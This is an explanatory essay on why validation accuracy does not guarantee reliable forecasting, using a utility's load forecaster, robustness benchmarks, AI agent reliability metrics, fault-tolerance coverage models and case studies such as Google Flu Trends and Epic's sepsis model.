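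R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the changed data that the straight line explains. The satellite result is the most encouraging for forecasters, because the changed data come from later years. Changing a model's settings or training it for longer moved it along the line but not off it.

Models usually lose accuracy on the changed data, sometimes a lot, even when their results fall on a straight line. The line shows only that the better models tend to remain better. To predict the size of the loss, the utility would need results for several models under the new conditions. If it had the data for that, it could test its own model directly.

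The findings of Miller and D'Amour conflict less than they appear to, because Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracy varied widely, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models that were nearly tied. A trend line that separates a 60% model from a 90% one may not help developers choose between models at 75.8% and 76.0%. They often face this harder choice, since models on a final shortlist tend to have similar scores.

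For some changes, there is no linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumours in images of breast tissue, using slides from a hospital that had contributed no training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs. The hospitals stained and scanned their slides differently. Training on artificially altered images reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

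Researchers have since found more exceptions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can turn the correlation negative, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on changed data. This could happen to a load forecaster with hundreds of inputs. If some of the recorded loads are wrong, a flexible model may fit the mistakes by giving weight to inputs that have nothing to do with load, such as a reading from a disused substation. This does little damage until those inputs start to behave differently.

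*Data Curation Matters* (2025) studies tables of data rather than images and warns that using the line to predict accuracy can give spurious results when models train on uncurated text embeddings (numerical representations of text). *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) takes it as established that language models with better scores on familiar text usually do better on unfamiliar text too. It removes that effect statistically before testing whether success on one unfamiliar test predicts success on another. So the general tendency still has support, but nobody can reliably tell in advance whether it will hold for a particular change.

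Accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a model can recognise unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image classifiers and found that detection of unfamiliar images improved as accuracy rose to about 76% (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, detection got very slightly worse as accuracy increased (correlation −0.08).

### Twenty-one forecasters with faulty inputs

Most of this research concerns classification. The most direct evidence on forecasting comes from *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 forecasting models on six datasets. Four record the temperature and load of electricity transformers, one records electricity use by 321 customers, and one records weather.

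In each test, the model uses 336 past readings to forecast the next 96. The benchmark then inserts a fault into the past readings and runs the model again. It compares both forecasts with the same actual values, so any increase in error comes from the fault. The benchmark covers four types of fault at five levels of severity, with 20 pairs of clean and faulty inputs for each combination on each dataset, for a total of 2,400 pairs.

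The benchmark places each fault where it is likely to do the most damage. It looks for stretches of data that contain a change in behaviour, lie near a peak or trough, or vary a lot. It also hides each stretch from a reference model and measures how much the forecast changes.

| Fault | What happens to the past readings | Rank correlation between clean and faulted results | Cases where squared error rose at least tenfold |
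|---|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | A brief spike or shift appears, with its timing distorted | 0.925 | 0 |
| Dependency fracture | Series that normally move together react at the wrong time or in the wrong direction | 0.952 | 0 |
| Regime-transition missingness | The trend, seasonal pattern and volatility change, and readings go missing around the change | 0.032 | 537 of 625 |
| Cascading failure | A faulty sensor distorts related series, which then lose readings | 0.055 | 347 of 625 |

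Zhao and colleagues call the shock and the dependency fracture observation-level faults because they don't change the process that generates the data. They call the regime transition, a lasting change in that process, and the cascade mechanism-level faults. The most accurate models on clean data stayed the most accurate under observation-level faults. Under mechanism-level faults, however, accuracy on clean data was practically no help in predicting which models would do best.

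The high correlations are less reassuring than they seem because the faults did little damage. Under the observation-level faults, no model's squared error typically rose by more than 18%, and under the dependency fracture the typical rise was about 0.1%. A fault that barely affects the forecasts can't change their ranking much, so these results show only that clean accuracy is a good guide when faults are almost harmless.

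The mechanism-level faults did serious damage. Zhao and colleagues call a tenfold rise in squared error catastrophic, which corresponds to a typical miss about 3.2 times as large. If the utility's usual miss of 20 MW grew that much, it would be 63 MW and exceed the reserve. Errors often grew far more than this. Here are seven of the models, with their ranks among the 21 in brackets:

| Model | Squared error, clean inputs | Squared error, faulty inputs | Robustness rank in the paper |
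|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS, a neural network | 0.449 (1) | 21.6 (4) | 7 |
| TimesFM, a pretrained model | 0.516 (2) | 162.7 (20) | 18 |
| iTransformer, an attention-based network | 0.529 (3) | 83.2 (11) | 21 |
| GRU, a recurrent network | 0.680 (12) | 0.775 (1) | 3 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 0.733 (14) | 0.780 (2) | 2 |
| FEDformer, a network that separates trend and season | 1.072 (20) | 24.3 (6) | 5 |
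| Naive, which repeats the last reading | 1.238 (21) | 129.5 (18) | 4 |

The three pretrained models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, had the largest errors on faulty inputs. On clean data, TimesFM ranked second in accuracy, Chronos 11th and Moirai 13th, so the paper's abstract overstates their performance when it describes such models as the most accurate on clean data.

### Does accuracy make a model fragile?

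Zhao and colleagues' main finding is that clean accuracy and robustness are negatively correlated (−0.544). They conclude that where mechanism-level faults are common, choosing the most accurate model can be worse than choosing at random. This would be a serious problem for anyone who selects models by validation score, but the finding depends on how the paper measures robustness.

The −0.544 comes from ranking the models by relative degradation, the percentage by which a model's error rises when the inputs are faulty. For the same increase in error, a more accurate model scores worse on this measure because its starting error is smaller. Suppose a fault raises one model's average error from 10 to 60 MW (500%) and another's from 30 to 90 MW (200%). The second model ranks as more robust, although its error is larger both with and without the fault.

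This happens in the paper's own results. The naive forecaster ranks fourth for robustness and N-BEATS seventh, but N-BEATS's error is about a third of the naive forecaster's on clean inputs and a sixth on faulty ones, so no utility would prefer the naive forecaster on these figures. Similarly, iTransformer ranks last for robustness but 11th of 21 by error on faulty inputs.

If we instead rank the models by their average error on faulty inputs, the correlation with clean accuracy is about 0.05. Without the three pretrained models, it is about 0.22, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only 18 models. The correlations for the separate fault types must also come from ranking by error, not by relative degradation. Under the time-warped shock, the naive forecaster doesn't degrade at all while N-BEATS degrades by 6%, and that pattern across the models could not produce a correlation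 of 0.925.

Zhao and colleagues use the median degradation because a few extreme cases dominate the average error. They say, correctly, that both rankings show clean accuracy does not predict robustness. But only relative degradation supports the stronger claim that choosing by accuracy favours less robust models. When models are judged by the errors a user would experience under these faults, choosing by clean accuracy is about as good as choosing at random.

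The errors of the two recurrent networks, GRU and LSTM, hardly changed under any fault. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these networks smooth out a fault as they process the readings in sequence. But a model can also be robust because it makes little use of recent data. For example, a forecaster that always predicted 1,000 MW would be perfectly robust by this measure but useless.

On the electricity data, the LSTM's squared error was about 0.64 with clean inputs and 0.77 with faulty ones, averaged over all types and severities of fault. TimesFM's was about 0.10 with clean inputs and 214 with faulty ones. The LSTM would therefore have the lower average squared error if faults affected more than about one day in 400. But on days with clean inputs, its typical error would be about 2.5 times as large. If TimesFM missed by 20 MW on such a day, the LSTM would miss by about 50 MW, which is the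 utility's whole reserve. A utility that counted failures instead of averaging squared error would probably keep TimesFM and accept an occasional very large error. It would do better if it could tell which days had faulty inputs and use the LSTM only on those.

### A regime change that never happened

Oddly, in TS-Fault's most damaging fault, the past readings show a new regime, but the values the model has to forecast come from the old one.

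Suppose the utility's records show that load rose from 1,000 to 1,300 MW over the past week. The right forecast is about 1,300 MW if a large data centre has just connected to the grid, but about 1,000 MW if someone has miscalibrated the main meter. A model given only past load cannot distinguish these cases. TS-Fault tests only the equivalent of the bad meter, so a model that follows recent data always does worse than one that ignores the change. In a test with a real data centre, the model that follows recent data would do better, and the other would be wrong every day until somebody retrained it.

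Zhao and colleagues say they designed the test to find out whether a model extrapolates a "spurious new regime". They kept the actual values fixed so that they could attribute any extra error to the input. As a result, the benchmark provides little evidence about how forecasters cope when conditions really change. The fixed values may also partly explain why pretrained models did poorly, since these models had no further training on the test datasets and had only the recent readings as information about the series. Zhao and colleagues instead suggest that pretrained models rely on strong assumptions about typical patterns and can't recover when a fault breaks those patterns. The results don't show which explanation is right.

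The faults are also very large. The naive forecaster repeats the last reading, so its error shows how far a fault has moved that reading. Under the false regime change, its squared error typically rose to about 275 times the clean figure, which means a miss about 17 times as large. If the utility's naive forecast is normally off by 30 MW, this fault would put it off by roughly 500 MW, or half the city's demand. Even at the mildest of the five levels, the naive forecaster's squared error averaged nearly ten times its clean value across the four fault types.

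An operator would notice a 500 MW jump, and a simple program would detect it by comparing each reading with last week's. TS-Fault feeds the faulty data straight to the model, so its results apply to models without the checks that most working systems have. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the faults instead of taking them from incident records, and that they used the same short training recipe for all the models they trained. They think longer training is unlikely to reverse the result, but they didn't test this.

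### Smaller sensor faults

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* covers problems that would be harder to notice. Its four datasets contain measurements of air quality in Beijing, a wind turbine's output, an electricity transformer, and freeway traffic around San Francisco. Like TS-Fault, it corrupts the past readings but not the actual outcomes. It leaves out regime changes and faults that spread from one sensor to another.

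The eight faults fall into three groups. Value faults include noise, spikes and slow drift. Timing faults stretch or compress part of the record. Availability faults are missing readings and stuck sensors, like the utility's frozen thermometer. All the faults except missing data affect at most half the eligible inputs. Severity varies evenly from zero to a fixed maximum, which for drift is 0.75 standard deviations of the normal readings. If the utility's temperatures have a standard deviation of 8°C, the maximum drift is 6°C, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary weather.

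The benchmark reports error on clean inputs, error under the most damaging fault, and relative degradation as three separate figures. Readers can therefore see whether a model that degraded sharply still had a lower error than its rivals, which prevents the confusion behind the −0.544. The paper found that accurate models could degrade sharply and that rankings on clean and faulty inputs could disagree. It doesn't claim that accuracy makes models fragile, and it treats low degradation as evidence of robustness only to the faults tested.

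Chronos-2, a pretrained model, also did poorly in this benchmark. It was no more accurate than repeating the last reading on clean data from Beijing and the wind turbine. On the transformer and traffic data, it had the largest degradation of any model under its most damaging fault. Two benchmarks have now found pretrained forecasters unusually sensitive to faulty inputs, although this one tested only a single model of that kind. The utility shouldn't assume that a model trained on a huge collection of time series has learned to handle a broken sensor.

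Training can make models more robust, but the best method depends on the fault. Where incorrect values caused most of the loss in accuracy, the largest improvements came from adversarial training, which alters the training inputs in the direction that most increases the error, and from randomized training, which adds random disturbances. On the traffic data, where missing and frozen readings caused most of the loss, training on examples of related faults worked better. The benchmark used different faults for training and scoring, so models could not score well just by memorising the faults they were trained on.

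The maximum severities are standard settings chosen to make datasets comparable, not estimates of how often or how badly real sensors fail. The paper therefore recommends using the benchmark to screen models, then testing them against faults recorded at the particular site. The utility has the raw feed from its six failure days, so it could easily run each candidate model on those readings and count how many of the six failures the model would have avoided. Six days are too few to give a precise failure rate, but the faults are real and come from the utility's own equipment.

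### Reliability in AI agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between accuracy and reliability in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

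They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data the tools returned, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They then calculated scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, and averaged them into an overall reliability score. They reported safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Most models handled failed tools and changed data formats well, but many were sensitive to a simple rewording of the instructions. The agents' stated confidence moved closer to their success rates, but on the research tasks it did not become a noticeably better guide to which attempts would succeed and which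 would fail.

Consistency remained low. The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, while one that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Two agents with 60% accuracy can differ widely in consistency. One might always complete the same 60% of tasks, while the other might have a 60% chance on every task. The consistent agent is easier to use safely because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

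These scores partly depend on accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy under disturbance divided by normal accuracy, which raises the same difficulty as relative degradation in TS-Fault. An agent that drops from 90% to 72% scores 0.8, and one that drops from 40% to 36% scores 0.9, though the first still completes twice as many tasks. Their predictability score instead favors more accurate agents. An agent that succeeds half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that does the same at 90% scores 0.91. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is subjective, and they tested only one agent design on each benchmark. Other metrics or agent designs could change the size of the gap.

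Forecasting failures are easier to manage when they are predictable. Suppose two load models each fail on six days a year, one only when the temperature exceeds 33°C and the other at random. The utility can cover most of the first model's failures by buying extra reserve for hot days, but it would have to hold extra reserve all year to cover the second's. Neither an average error nor a count of failures would distinguish the two models.

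Consistency between runs matters much less for forecasting, because most fitted load models give the same forecast every time they receive the same inputs. The closest equivalent is the variation between copies of a model trained with different random seeds, which D'Amour and colleagues measured. Sensitivity to wording doesn't apply to a model that takes only numbers as input, although a renamed data column could break the software around it.

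The agent study's trend over time is also not evidence that forecasters are becoming more accurate without becoming more reliable. TS-Fault compares old and new forecasting methods, and the two most robust by error on faulty inputs are long-established recurrent networks, but it was not designed to track progress from year to year.

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that more capable models will become reliable without separate work on reliability. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be reliable but point out that current agents are far from perfect. A load forecaster will never be perfectly accurate, because nobody can know exactly how much electricity a city will use tomorrow, but it doesn't need to be as long as its errors stay within the reserve.

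## Why require detection, diagnosis and recovery as well?

The utility's load forecaster fails on six days a year, and its backtest showed none of them. The utility could look for a more accurate model. It could also make sure that somebody notices each failure, works out the cause and gets good forecasts back before customers lose power. The argument for requiring these capacities, however good the validation score, has four premises:

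1. Some failures will occur in operation that validation did not show.
2. The harm they do depends on how long they last and whether anyone acts on them.
3. Detection, diagnosis and recovery limit that harm.
4. A validation score does not reveal whether a system has these capacities.

If all four are true, an organisation has to test the capacities separately. Detection here means recognising, in time to act, that forecasts are failing or about to fail. Diagnosis means identifying the fault well enough to choose a remedy. Recovery means returning to forecasts that meet the requirement, through a fallback, a repair or a new model.

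The utility's record supports the claim that validation misses some failures. The claim about what a score shows is also fairly safe, since the score covers only the model, not the people and equipment around it. It is less obvious that people who notice a failure can do much about it.

Suppose the six failures come in two spells of three days, each caused by a frozen temperature sensor. Every evening, staff compare the day's load with the forecast, early enough to change the next day's schedule. They can't correct the schedule for the first day of a spell, but they can for the other two, which covers four of the six failures. If the failures fall on six isolated days instead, the evening check comes too late for all of them. Staff would then need a check that finds the frozen sensor before the forecast goes wrong.

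### Coverage

Computer engineers studied this problem in machines built with spare parts. Bobbio (1990), in *Dependability analysis of fault-tolerant systems*, credits the pioneering work to Bouricius and colleagues at IBM. They analysed a system that recovers from a fault by switching in a spare module, and they reduced its whole recovery strategy to one number, the coverage factor, which is the probability that the system survives a failure without irreparable damage.

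Coverage can matter far more than the number of spares. Wu, in *Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, shows that under certain conditions the chance of system failure is roughly

n × λ × T × (1 − c)

where n is the number of identical units, λ is each unit's failure rate, T is the length of the mission and c is the coverage of the first failure. Take four flight computers, any one of which can do the job, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in an hour. If their failures are independent, the chance that all four fail in a one-hour flight is about 1 in 10 quadrillion. But if the system mishandles 0.8% of first failures, its chance of failing is about 3 in a million. Almost all the risk comes from mishandling one broken computer.

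The 0.8% comes from test data that Wu used for a flight control system, in which coverage depended on how many computers were still working:

| Working computers | How the system finds a faulty one | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Majority vote | 99.2% |
| 3 | Majority vote | 99% |
| 2 | Comparison | 89% |
| 1 | Self-monitoring | 75% |

A utility with a single temperature sensor has much the same problem as the last computer. With three sensors in the city, it could compare their readings and disregard a frozen sensor that disagreed with the other two.

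Arnold (1973), in *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model*, reached a similar conclusion about repairable duplicated systems. In principle, such a system stops only after two faults, but usually a few faults can stop it on their own, and even a small number of these can greatly shorten the average time to failure.

Later work divided coverage into stages. *Application of Fuzzy Assessing for Reliability Decision Making* (2017) mentions a model with three phases: detecting a failure, locating it and recovering from it. The same division works for a forecaster:

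Harmful failures per year = failures per year × (1 − d × g × r)

Here d is the probability of detecting a failure in time, g is the probability of choosing the right remedy once the failure is detected, and r is the probability that the right remedy works. Suppose the utility has d = 0.9, g = 0.9 and r = 0.95. Of its six failures a year, 0.6 go undetected on average. Of the 5.4 detected, about 0.5 get the wrong remedy. Of the 4.9 that get the right one, about 0.2 do harm because the remedy doesn't work. That leaves about 1.4 harmful failures a year. A utility with none of these capacities would have 3 a year even if a new model halved its failures.

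### When the better model wins

Coverage in this example is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77%. The new model would do better if coverage were below 50%. Coverage can fall that low even if no stage is terrible, since three stages that each work 79% of the time give just under 50%.

| d | g | r | Coverage | Harmful failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 77% | 1.4 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 49% | 3.0 |
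| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 43% | 3.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 34% | 3.9 |

The new model would also be the better option if it removed more than 77% of the failures instead of half. If the utility both halved the failures and covered 77% of the rest, it would have about 0.7 harmful failures a year.

These comparisons are accurate only if the three probabilities are. Pan and colleagues warn that multiplying the reliabilities of separate components gives the wrong answer when the components tend to fail together. For example, a monitor that uses the same temperature reading as the model will probably miss a frozen sensor, even if it detects other faults well.

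Coverage also depends on the type of failure. Wu calls it "highly scenario dependent" and very difficult to estimate. Suppose the utility covers 95% of failures caused by sensors but only 20% of those caused by record heat. If five sensor failures and one heat failure occur in a year, about one of the six causes harm. If the numbers are reversed, about four do, even with the same staff and equipment.

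The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the fallback fails on 20 days in 365, every 20 needless switches to it add about one failure.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. The official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) typically arrived about two weeks late, so a good estimate would have given health services earlier warning. In *Detecting Influenza Epidemics Using Search Engine Query Data* (2009), Ginsberg and colleagues tested the model on withheld data from 2007–08 and found an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across nine regions.

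*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the estimates were later too high in 100 out of 108 weeks, starting in August 2011. During the 2012–13 season they reached more than double the CDC's figure. Correlation can't reveal this kind of error, because doubling every estimate would still leave it at 0.97.

Detecting the problem was easy, since the CDC published the correct figures every week. The errors also persisted, so one week's error helped to predict the next. Lazer and colleagues found that projecting the CDC's old figures forward gave an average error about a third smaller than Google's. Combining those figures with Google's estimates cut Google's error by about half. A workable fallback and a workable correction were therefore available while the estimates ran high, but there was no routine that used the weekly comparison to trigger either of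 them.

Diagnosis was harder. Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, had altered what people typed, but outsiders could not check because Google had not published the full list of search terms in the model.

Google had already revised the model in 2009, after it missed the first wave of swine flu, and the long run of overestimates came later. So a new model does not always fix the problem permanently. The case is weaker evidence about harm, because Lazer and colleagues studied accuracy and did not measure whether anybody made a worse decision.

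### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

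The usual score for such a model is the AUROC, the chance that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher risk than a random patient without it. Guessing scores 50%, and Epic reported 76–83% for its model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 63%. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and raised alerts for 6,971 patients, only 12% of whom had sepsis.

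Much of the gap came from how success was defined. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore learning to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh adds that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

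A later Michigan study showed the effect of timing more clearly. *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the model's accuracy was 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they used only data from before the patient met sepsis criteria, and 53% when they used only predictions from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that the median lead time in two county emergency departments was zero minutes, so the typical alert came as the patient became septic and left little time to act.

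Epic validated its model badly, and a better validation would have exposed the problem, so this case is poor evidence that validation can't work. But hundreds of hospitals were using the model, and the Michigan study came out three years after its release. The missing capacity was detection of failures in the model itself. Each hospital had its own patients' outcomes, so it could have compared alerts with diagnoses in its first few months of using the model.

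Detecting a change is not always enough to show how to respond. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports a jump in sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic. A jump like that is easy to see, but it could mean that more patients were developing sepsis or that the model was mistaking COVID-19 for it. A hospital would need more nurses in the first case and a different alert threshold in the second.

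Epic released a second version in 2022, which lets us test the objection that a better model is the simpler fix. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version was clearly better at every site, with the AUROC rising from 65–84% to 82–92%. Epic's own AUROC figures for the new version, 83–86%, were close to what the outside researchers found. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis rose from 7–14% to 13–26%.

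The model still needed checking. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many cases or overload its staff with alerts. The study also had to leave out patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and the hospital has to find them some other way. If we count them as missed, the share of cases caught falls from 60% to about 42%.

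A better model also helps only the organisations that install it. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, and 95 were using the second. Some may have had good reasons to keep the first version, since it did reasonably well at one of the four sites. But an organisation that had never checked its own results wouldn't know whether the first version worked well there.

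### A system that outlived its builder

In *The Fifth Column*, Gorman (2026) describes a forecasting and optimization system he built for an unnamed company. A formal audit found that it saved more than 20 times its development cost in the first year. It ran without interruption for more than two years, and people monitored it less often as confidence grew.

Then a recession arrived, and the system, which had learned from years of stable demand, overestimated demand week after week. It also assumed that capacity was scarce, which was no longer true. Nobody was monitoring the forecasts. The company had let Gorman go months earlier to save money, and nobody left understood why the system made its recommendations. Users lost confidence, and the company shut the system down and went back to its old rules of thumb.

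Detection failed here, although a simple check might have been enough. Gorman suggests an automatic alert when forecasts have been too high for three weeks running. Diagnosis failed too, because the only person who could have done it had left. The company could fall back on its old rules, but it did so only after users had lost trust in the system, and it never recovered the savings.

Gorman also explains how improvements had made diagnosis harder. Over two years the company added finer geographic detail, more customer segments and a more precise model of incentives. Each addition was reasonable on its own, but together they meant users had to take the system's recommendations on faith.

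A more accurate model may be harder to diagnose, which complicates the choice between a better model and better coverage. Suppose the utility's new model cuts failures from 6 to 3 a year, but is so complicated that g falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Harmful failures would rise from 1.4 to 2.2 a year. The new model reduces harmful failures only if g stays above about 0.63.

Gorman's account is one man's memory of his own system, with no error figures that others could check. He admits a personal interest when he recommends keeping the original developer on a retainer. He also notes that journals publish far more successes than failures, which makes his story valuable but also means nobody knows how many neglected systems have worked well for years.

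### Monitors that fail

A monitor can be wrong too, so requiring one seems to move the validation problem to the monitor. *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a failure monitor that accounts for how errors spread through a network. The researchers scored it from 0 to 1, with higher scores for catching more failures with fewer false alarms. On large networks of oscillators, which swing back and forth and influence one another, it scored 0.13 higher than a monitor without this feature on familiar layouts and 0.09 higher on new ones. On networks whose members settle on a shared value, it scored slightly lower than the simpler monitor, so testing it only on oscillators would have overstated its advantage.

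Monitors can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends checking both that a monitoring program is running and that it is still collecting and delivering evidence. If the utility's monitor compares its temperature sensor with the next town's, and the link to that town breaks in March, the program may keep reporting no problems all summer.

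But a monitor doesn't have to be nearly perfect to be useful, and it is much easier to test than a very low failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the utility's system fails no more than once in ten years, engineers would have to run it for thirty years without a failure. To show that a monitor detects at least 90% of faults, they need 29 detections in a row, because a monitor below 90% would have less than a 5% chance of managing that (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). They can run all 29 tests in an afternoon by freezing the sensor reading in a copy of the system. Five successes in five drills, each running from detection to working forecasts, are enough to show with the same confidence that coverage is above 50%, the level at which it beats halving the failures.

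These figures assume that the drills resemble real failures, and engineers can only rehearse faults they have thought of. The utility could replay the data from its six failure days, but if its staff designed their procedures around those days, success would prove little. The drills should also end with a check of the forecasts because, as *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* points out, running a repair command doesn't show that the service recovered.

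### One remedy for every fault

If the utility switches to last week's load whenever anything looks wrong, it may not need to know the cause. If one remedy suits every fault, g is 1 and harmful failures fall from 1.4 to 0.9.

Some evidence supports acting first and investigating later. *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Faulttolerant Systems* found that trying to recover a component after an error, in the hope that the fault is temporary, can make a system less reliable than removing the component immediately. For the utility, that would mean switching away from a suspect sensor before trying to restart it.

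Few remedies suit every fault. Suppose four of the utility's six failures come from frozen sensors and two from sudden heat waves. Last week's load is a decent substitute forecast when a sensor freezes, but a bad one for the first hot day of the year. If this fallback works 95% of the time for sensor failures and 20% of the time for heat waves, and detection stays at 90%, about 2.2 harmful failures remain. If staff could tell the two faults apart 90% of the time, and had a remedy for heat waves that worked as well as the one for sensors, the number would fall back to 1.4.

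One fallback may be good enough for the first day, but if it fails on 20 days a year, it will fail once or twice in a month of continuous use. The utility can reasonably postpone diagnosing the fault until after the switch, but it can't skip diagnosis unless it is content to run on the fallback indefinitely.

### Forecasts that can't be taken back

The utility can usually change its plans. If staff find a bad forecast at noon the day before, they can still schedule another power station. If they find it at six the next morning, they may have only fast-starting generators and power bought from neighbours, which cost more. If they find it only after customers lose power, they can still prevent the next failure.

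Some decisions leave even less room for recovery. Suppose the utility builds a power station because a forecast says demand will rise by 30% in ten years. If demand stays flat, diagnosing the error in year ten won't get the money back, however good the diagnosis. A monitor can help only if it reveals a possible problem before the utility commits to building, for example by showing that the forecast relies on population figures that have since been corrected. The utility would protect itself better by building in stages or choosing a plant it could sell.

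The argument for requiring recovery is therefore strongest for forecasts that people repeat often and can revise. For a single irreversible decision, people have to rely mostly on accuracy and a margin for error.

### Whether it is worth the cost

Gorman says that maintaining and improving analytical software is normally expected to cost 15–20% of its development cost each year. If his system had cost $500,000 to build, upkeep would have cost $75,000–100,000 a year and the system would have saved more than $10 million in its first year, so the upkeep would have been worth paying for.

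The calculation gives a different result for other systems. At the utility, 77% coverage prevents about 4.6 harmful failures a year. If the people and equipment needed for that coverage cost $75,000–100,000 a year, they pay for themselves when a harmful failure costs more than about $16,000–22,000. An electricity shortage in a city could easily cost more than that.

A bakery that forecasts how many croissants to bake might lose $50 on a bad day. Preventing 4.6 bad days a year would save it $230, which won't pay for an engineer or a monitoring program. The baker will see the unsold croissants at closing time and can bake fewer the next day.

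## How can a system tell that its forecasts are failing?

Suppose the utility's temperature sensor freezes on Monday and causes a failure on Friday. Staff could find the fault on Monday by checking the sensor's readings. They could become suspicious on Thursday, when the model issues Friday's forecast, because a second model gives a very different figure. Or they could find out on Friday evening, when the actual load turns out to be 100 MW above the forecast. Earlier signals give staff more time to act, but they are indirect, since an odd reading doesn't always lead to a bad forecast. Only the error shows directly that the forecast failed, and by then it is too late to prevent the first failure.

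### Catches, false alarms and delay

A detector is any check that raises an alarm when forecasts seem to be failing. To grade a detector, the utility needs to know what share of failures it catches, how long it takes to catch them, and how often it raises an alarm on an ordinary day. The share caught means little by itself, because a detector that raised an alarm every day would catch every failure.

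Take a detector that catches 90% of the utility's six failing days a year. The other 359 days are ordinary.

| False-alarm rate on ordinary days | Failures caught per year | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.4 | 3.6 | 60% |
| 5% | 5.4 | 18 | 23% |

Ordinary days outnumber failing days by about sixty to one, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about three false alarms for every failing day. As the forecaster improves, failures become rarer and a smaller share of alarms are true. If the forecaster failed only once in ten years, about 2% of the alarms from the detector with the 1% false-alarm rate would be true.

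Whether 23% is good enough depends on what responding to an alarm costs. If checking one takes $500 of staff time and an undetected failure costs $20,000, checking prevents up to $4,600 in losses per alarm on average, so staff should check them all. If they switch to last week's load without checking, the 18 needless switches add about one failure a year. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) compares several standard detectors by whether acting on their alarms is worth the cost.

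In *A new approach for detecting shifts in forecast accuracy*, Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018) argue that common statistical tests guard so heavily against false alarms that they tend to miss real breakdowns when data are scarce. Their own procedure, designed with central banks in mind, takes account of the consequences of missing a breakdown.

*Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors* (Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov, 2025) averages the detection delay only over trials in which the detector raised an alarm. A detector that finds only sudden, obvious changes can have a short average delay, so the average is useful only alongside the share of changes detected.

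### Checks on the inputs

The easiest checks are for impossible readings. *Quality Assurance of Predictive Models in Intelligent Systems* (Vrbančič, Lahovnik and Podgorelec) describes two ways to set up such checks. Engineers can write rules by hand, or they can write a schema, a description of what correct data look like, and have software compare each new batch with it. The paper's example is Airly, a platform that forecasts air pollution at 21 measuring stations in Slovenia and checks data against a schema before passing them to the next step.

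The utility might use four rules for temperature:

| Rule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every hourly reading is present | A broken data link | A frozen sensor |
| The reading is between −25°C and 45°C | An error code such as −999 | A sensor frozen at 18°C |
| The reading has changed in the past six hours | A frozen sensor | A slow drift |
| The reading is within 5°C of the next town's | A large drift | A fault that affects both towns |

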